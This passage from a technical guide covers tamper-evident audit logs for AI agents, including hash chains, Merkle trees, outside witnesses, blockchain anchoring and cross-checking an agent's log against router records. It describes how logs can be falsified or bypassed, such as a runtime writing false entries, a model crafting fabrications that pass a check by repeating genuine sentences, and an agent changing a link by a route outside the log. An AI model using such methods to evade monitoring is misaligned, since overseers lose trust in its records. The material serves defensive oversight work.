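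*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that requires little computation, protects earlier entries in this way and also stops the intruder from reading them. Neither method makes entries written after the break-in trustworthy. The protection also fails if a backup of the server contains an old key, and anyone who gets the auditor's copy of *k*<sub>0</sub> can forge the entire log.

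Many Linux computers keep their system logs with journald, which can seal entries under keys that change with time. If the clock jumps backwards, journald may already have erased the key for the earlier time and cannot recover it, as its developer Poettering explains in *Tempering the Logging Data when Knowing the Verification Key / Time Synchronization*. In *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice* (2023), Dörre and Ottenhues found several vulnerabilities in journald caused by a gap between the theory and how the software used it. The Linux supplier SUSE lists a flaw that let an attacker cut off the end of a sealed log and resume sealing without the integrity check reporting an error. The developers reportedly denied that this was a security vulnerability. SUSE rates its severity as low and its status as resolved.

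### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

Checking one old entry in a hash chain can mean processing every later entry. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, the server computes:

*h*<sub>12</sub> = H(*h*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>2</sub>)

*h*<sub>34</sub> = H(*h*<sub>3</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>4</sub>)

root = H(*h*<sub>12</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>34</sub>)

Here *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>4</sub> are the hashes of the individual entries. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, up to the root, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates with a similar tree.

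To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the server supplies the entry along with *h*<sub>4</sub> and *h*<sub>12</sub>. The auditor hashes the entry to get *h*<sub>3</sub>, combines it with *h*<sub>4</sub> to get *h*<sub>34</sub>, combines that with *h*<sub>12</sub>, and compares the result with a trusted copy of the root. A log of four entries requires two supplied hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576, a proof for one entry among a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

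Crosby and Wallach say a log server must be able to prove that an individual entry is still present and that the current log is consistent with its earlier versions. A short list of hashes can prove either. Their tree-based log handled more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits per second, so speed should not be an obstacle for an agent that makes a few tool calls a minute.

The auditor still needs a trustworthy copy of the root, which an outside *witness* can provide. At regular intervals, for example every minute, the operator sends the witness the log's latest root and a proof that the log still contains everything the previous root covered. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new root. An intruder who rewrites the 02:16 entry cannot produce such a proof, so the witness refuses to sign. The witness sees only hashes, so it learns nothing about routers or customers.

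A witness can also stop an operator from showing different logs to different people. For example, the operator might show its regulator a log that includes the change to link A and show a customer one that omits it. Both logs can be valid chains, but an honest witness will sign only one.

The witness must be independent of whoever might want to change the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log run within the operator's organisation can reveal tampering but still requires outsiders to trust the operator. If the operator's network team runs the log server, the finance department might be an independent enough witness to catch an intruder or a dishonest engineer. In a dispute with another company, the operator would need an outside auditor or several unrelated witnesses. Someone also has to compare the signed root with the log, because the root alone does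 not show whether the log has been changed.

### Agent Flight Recorder and blockchain anchoring

Agent Flight Recorder combines a hash chain with Merkle trees and publishes the roots on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. It groups events into batches, and each published root also covers the previous one, so nobody can remove a whole batch unnoticed. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared it with a plain text log, mostly using simulated agent activity:

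| Measure | Plain log | Agent Flight Recorder |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median time to record an event | 0.020 ms | 0.048 ms |
| Time within which 99% of events finished | 0.031 ms | 30 ms |
| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |
| Fees per 100,000 events, on a low-cost network built on Ethereum | None | $2.30 |
| Fees per 100,000 events, on Ethereum itself | None | $6,885 |

The delay is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its model to respond. The occasional 30 ms delay comes from preparing and signing a blockchain transaction, which the software could do in the background. The fees are estimates for publishing one root per 100 events, based on test-network measurements and assumed prices. At one event per second, that leaves up to 100 seconds of recent history without outside protection. Publishing a root every 10 events cuts this to 10 seconds and raises the fee on the low-cost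 network to about $23.

In tests, the full system detected every edited, deleted, reordered or forked log, where a fork is a second version of the history. Only the version with published roots detected forks. This supports keeping an outside copy of the root, but it doesn't show that the copy must be on a blockchain. A witness's signed copy would have exposed the same forks, but the experiment didn't include one.

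Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain suits organisations that have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. They consider a hash chain on append-only storage enough for internal audits. They add that a public log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when two companies already share an auditor.

Even on a blockchain, the parties have to know in advance which account belongs to the operator. They also have to arrange for the operator to supply the entries and proofs, because the blockchain holds only the roots. If the operator loses the entries, the root proves that a log existed but cannot be used to restore it. An operator can also delay publishing a root while it rewrites recent events, so someone has to watch for late roots.

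For the router agent, a witness would normally be enough. If another company owns link A, the two companies can sign each other's roots every minute, so each has evidence that the other cannot later withdraw. A blockchain is more useful when agents deal with many organisations that have no common witness.

### Integrity and completeness

*Integrity* means nobody has changed the recorded entries, and *completeness* means every relevant event has an entry. Neither a witness nor a blockchain can reveal an event that the recorder never received. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals.

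Zhao proves that a log written only by the party under audit cannot show that it is complete. If an agent changes link A and also changes link B by a route that bypasses the log, the entries, hashes and signatures are the same as if it had changed only link A. Any test that reads only this log must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and if that answer is "the agent changed only link A", it is wrong when the agent also changed link B.

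Proving that an agent broke a rule is easier than proving that it never did. If every change needs an approved grant, an auditor can prove a violation with one reliable record of a change and a complete list of grants, none of which covers that change. To prove that the agent always complied, the auditor needs evidence that the records include every action. Zhao therefore allows a third verdict, "undecidable". If the operator lost an hour of approval records during a server move, the auditor should report the missing records rather than conclude that nobody approved the changes made in that hour.

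Sequence numbers can reveal some missing log entries. If the gateway numbers every command and the log contains 481, 482 and 484, the entry for command 483 is missing. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate recorders at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegations. Each recorder numbers its own entries and keeps its signing key where the agent cannot reach it. The numbering cannot reveal an action that bypasses all five points, because no recorder assigns it a number.

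Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events. According to Zhao, this duty applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. The IETF draft addresses integrity by requiring audit records to be tamper-evident. Zhao proposes that official guidance also require a second, independent writer of log records for every class of consequential action.

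### The 28-case experiment

To illustrate the difference, Zhao cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the runtime log of aider, a coding agent. They then made the runtime write false records while it worked. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced.

The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, because the runtime had hashed the false records as it wrote them. A second log, kept outside the runtime, recorded everything passing between the runtime and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Software compared the two logs, treating anything found only in the outside log as an omission and anything found only in the runtime's log as a fabrication. This comparison exposed the falsified logs in all 28 runs.

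This was an easy test, since the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before collecting any records, then made 66 alterations to records from three coding agents. The comparison found 64 of them. It raised no false alarms about fabrications in the 84 unaltered records, and the omissions it reported there were tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

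In an earlier test on 115 records, the number of false alarms depended heavily on the rules. The comparison found 109 alterations, but with the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of the 115 genuine records. After they read the records and added exceptions, it flagged only one genuine record. An operator can therefore expect to spend time adjusting such a system before its alerts are useful.

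Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and asked it to insert fabrications that would pass the check. None of the 65 attempts that used new text passed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record did. After the researchers changed one line of a stricter version of the check, it caught all 50 attempts in the next round.

False log entries are harder to detect when the runtime also gives the model the same false information, because the traffic to the model then matches the log. The researchers tested this by altering the output of failing software tests so that the model and the log both received a passing result. The outside log had also captured the test program's exit code, which indicates whether the program succeeded, directly from the operating system. The exit code revealed the falsification in all 11 runs that had a failing result.

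These tests covered five coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes, so the exact rates may not apply to network operations. The method works only if the agent cannot bypass the outside log, so in the 84-run test the researchers blocked every other network connection. They also obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in those runs, and each matched the outside log exactly. Such copies let an auditor check whether the operator has rewritten its record of the model's replies.

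### Comparing the agent's log with the device's

A router can serve as the second writer because it keeps its own record of configuration changes. ASD's ACSC recommends checking agents' reports against system logs with several independent monitors. For router 7, a comparison might find:

| Change | Gateway's log | Router's log | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:16, link A cost set to 1,000 | Command 481 | Present | Nothing, if all the details match |
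| 02:31, link B cost set to 1,000 | Absent | Present, under netops-agent's account | Did someone bypass the gateway, or did the gateway omit an entry? |
| 02:40, link A cost set to 10 | Command 482 | Absent | Did the router reject the command or lose its record? |

The operator has to compare the logs in both directions, because searching the router's log only for the gateway's commands would miss the change to link B. The comparison is more reliable if both logs contain the same command number. Some routers accept a comment with each change, and the gateway can put the number there. On other routers, the operator has to match the time, target and new value, which requires accurate clocks.

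The entry for link B does not prove that the agent made the change. In one of Zhao's examples, a mail gateway recorded four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's signed log contains only three. People could also use that account, so it is unclear who sent the fourth email. The operator can avoid this ambiguity by giving the gateway its own router account and letting nobody else use it.

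The comparison is also weak if one person can change both logs. An intruder with administrator access to router 7 could bypass the gateway and then delete the router's entry. The router should send each entry immediately to a server that the gateway's administrators do not control. The operator can then compare the logs every few minutes and check the router's current settings against those the logged commands should have produced. This check can reveal a change missing from both logs, unless someone has reversed it.

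The pump's Modbus controller may have no log to compare, so the water company can instead use the readings that leave the control network over the one-way link. If pump 3 speeds up when the gateway has sent no command, either someone changed its speed by another route or the equipment is faulty.

### Requests to delete entries

Deleting log entries is sometimes legitimate, but it can also hide an attack. The intruder in Cloudflare's Salesforce account copied the company's support cases, then deleted the record of the job that had copied them. ASD's ACSC advises operators to hold any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it. Under that rule, the patching agent in its hypothetical example could have installed the patch but would have needed a person's approval before cleaning up the firewall logs.

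The reviewer of a request to delete log entries should see who made it, which entries it covers and whether an investigation needs them. Neither the agent nor the person who instructed it should be able to approve the deletion. To avoid consent fatigue, the operator should let routine entries expire on a fixed schedule that the agent cannot change, with a way to suspend it during an investigation. Other deletion requests should then be rare enough for reviewers to examine each one carefully.

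The log also needs to record deletions. *aiAuthZ* clears the encrypted contents of expired entries but keeps their hashes and recorded decisions, and adds an entry about the removal. An auditor can still verify the chain and see, for example, that the gateway allowed a command at 02:16, after the operator has erased the details.

### Log volume and privacy

The long, repetitive logs that ASD's ACSC warns about come partly from the agent loop, which sends the whole accumulated text to the model in every round. Suppose each of 40 rounds adds 5 kilobytes. Saving every request in full takes

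5 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 4,100 kilobytes

If the server saves each new piece of text once and then refers to it by its hash, it needs about 200 kilobytes, plus the references. Dai and colleagues found a similar difference. Their outside log could have been just 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, but it was 2.78 times the size because two agents rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept every version.

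Volume also makes important entries harder to find. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incidents, a text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. Searching a dedicated field for the policy decision returned only the correct entry. The researchers wrote both the incidents and the searches, so the gain in a real investigation may be smaller. Still, separate fields help when an engineer needs an answer during an outage.

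The router agent's log may contain customers' names and network details that would help an attacker, so the operator should limit what the log records and who can read it. The gateway can record a token's identifier instead of the token. Zhao recommends that the independent log keep only the fields an auditor needs, with limits on access and storage time.

Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the contents of each event under a separate key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and cannot work out the others. The software derives all the event keys in a batch from one batch key, so a court order for that key would expose every event in the batch.

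Destroying keys can also serve as deletion, since nobody can then read the encrypted text. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that destroying an event's own key is not enough, because the operator could derive it again from the batch key. Under their formula, the operator could also derive the batch key from a master secret, so permanent erasure would require destroying that secret too or using independent random keys. They leave open whether such erasure satisfies European privacy law.

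Someone can also recover short values from the remaining hashes. With the hash of a customer's phone number, they can hash every possible number until one matches. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it, storing that string with the encrypted contents, and erasing both together.
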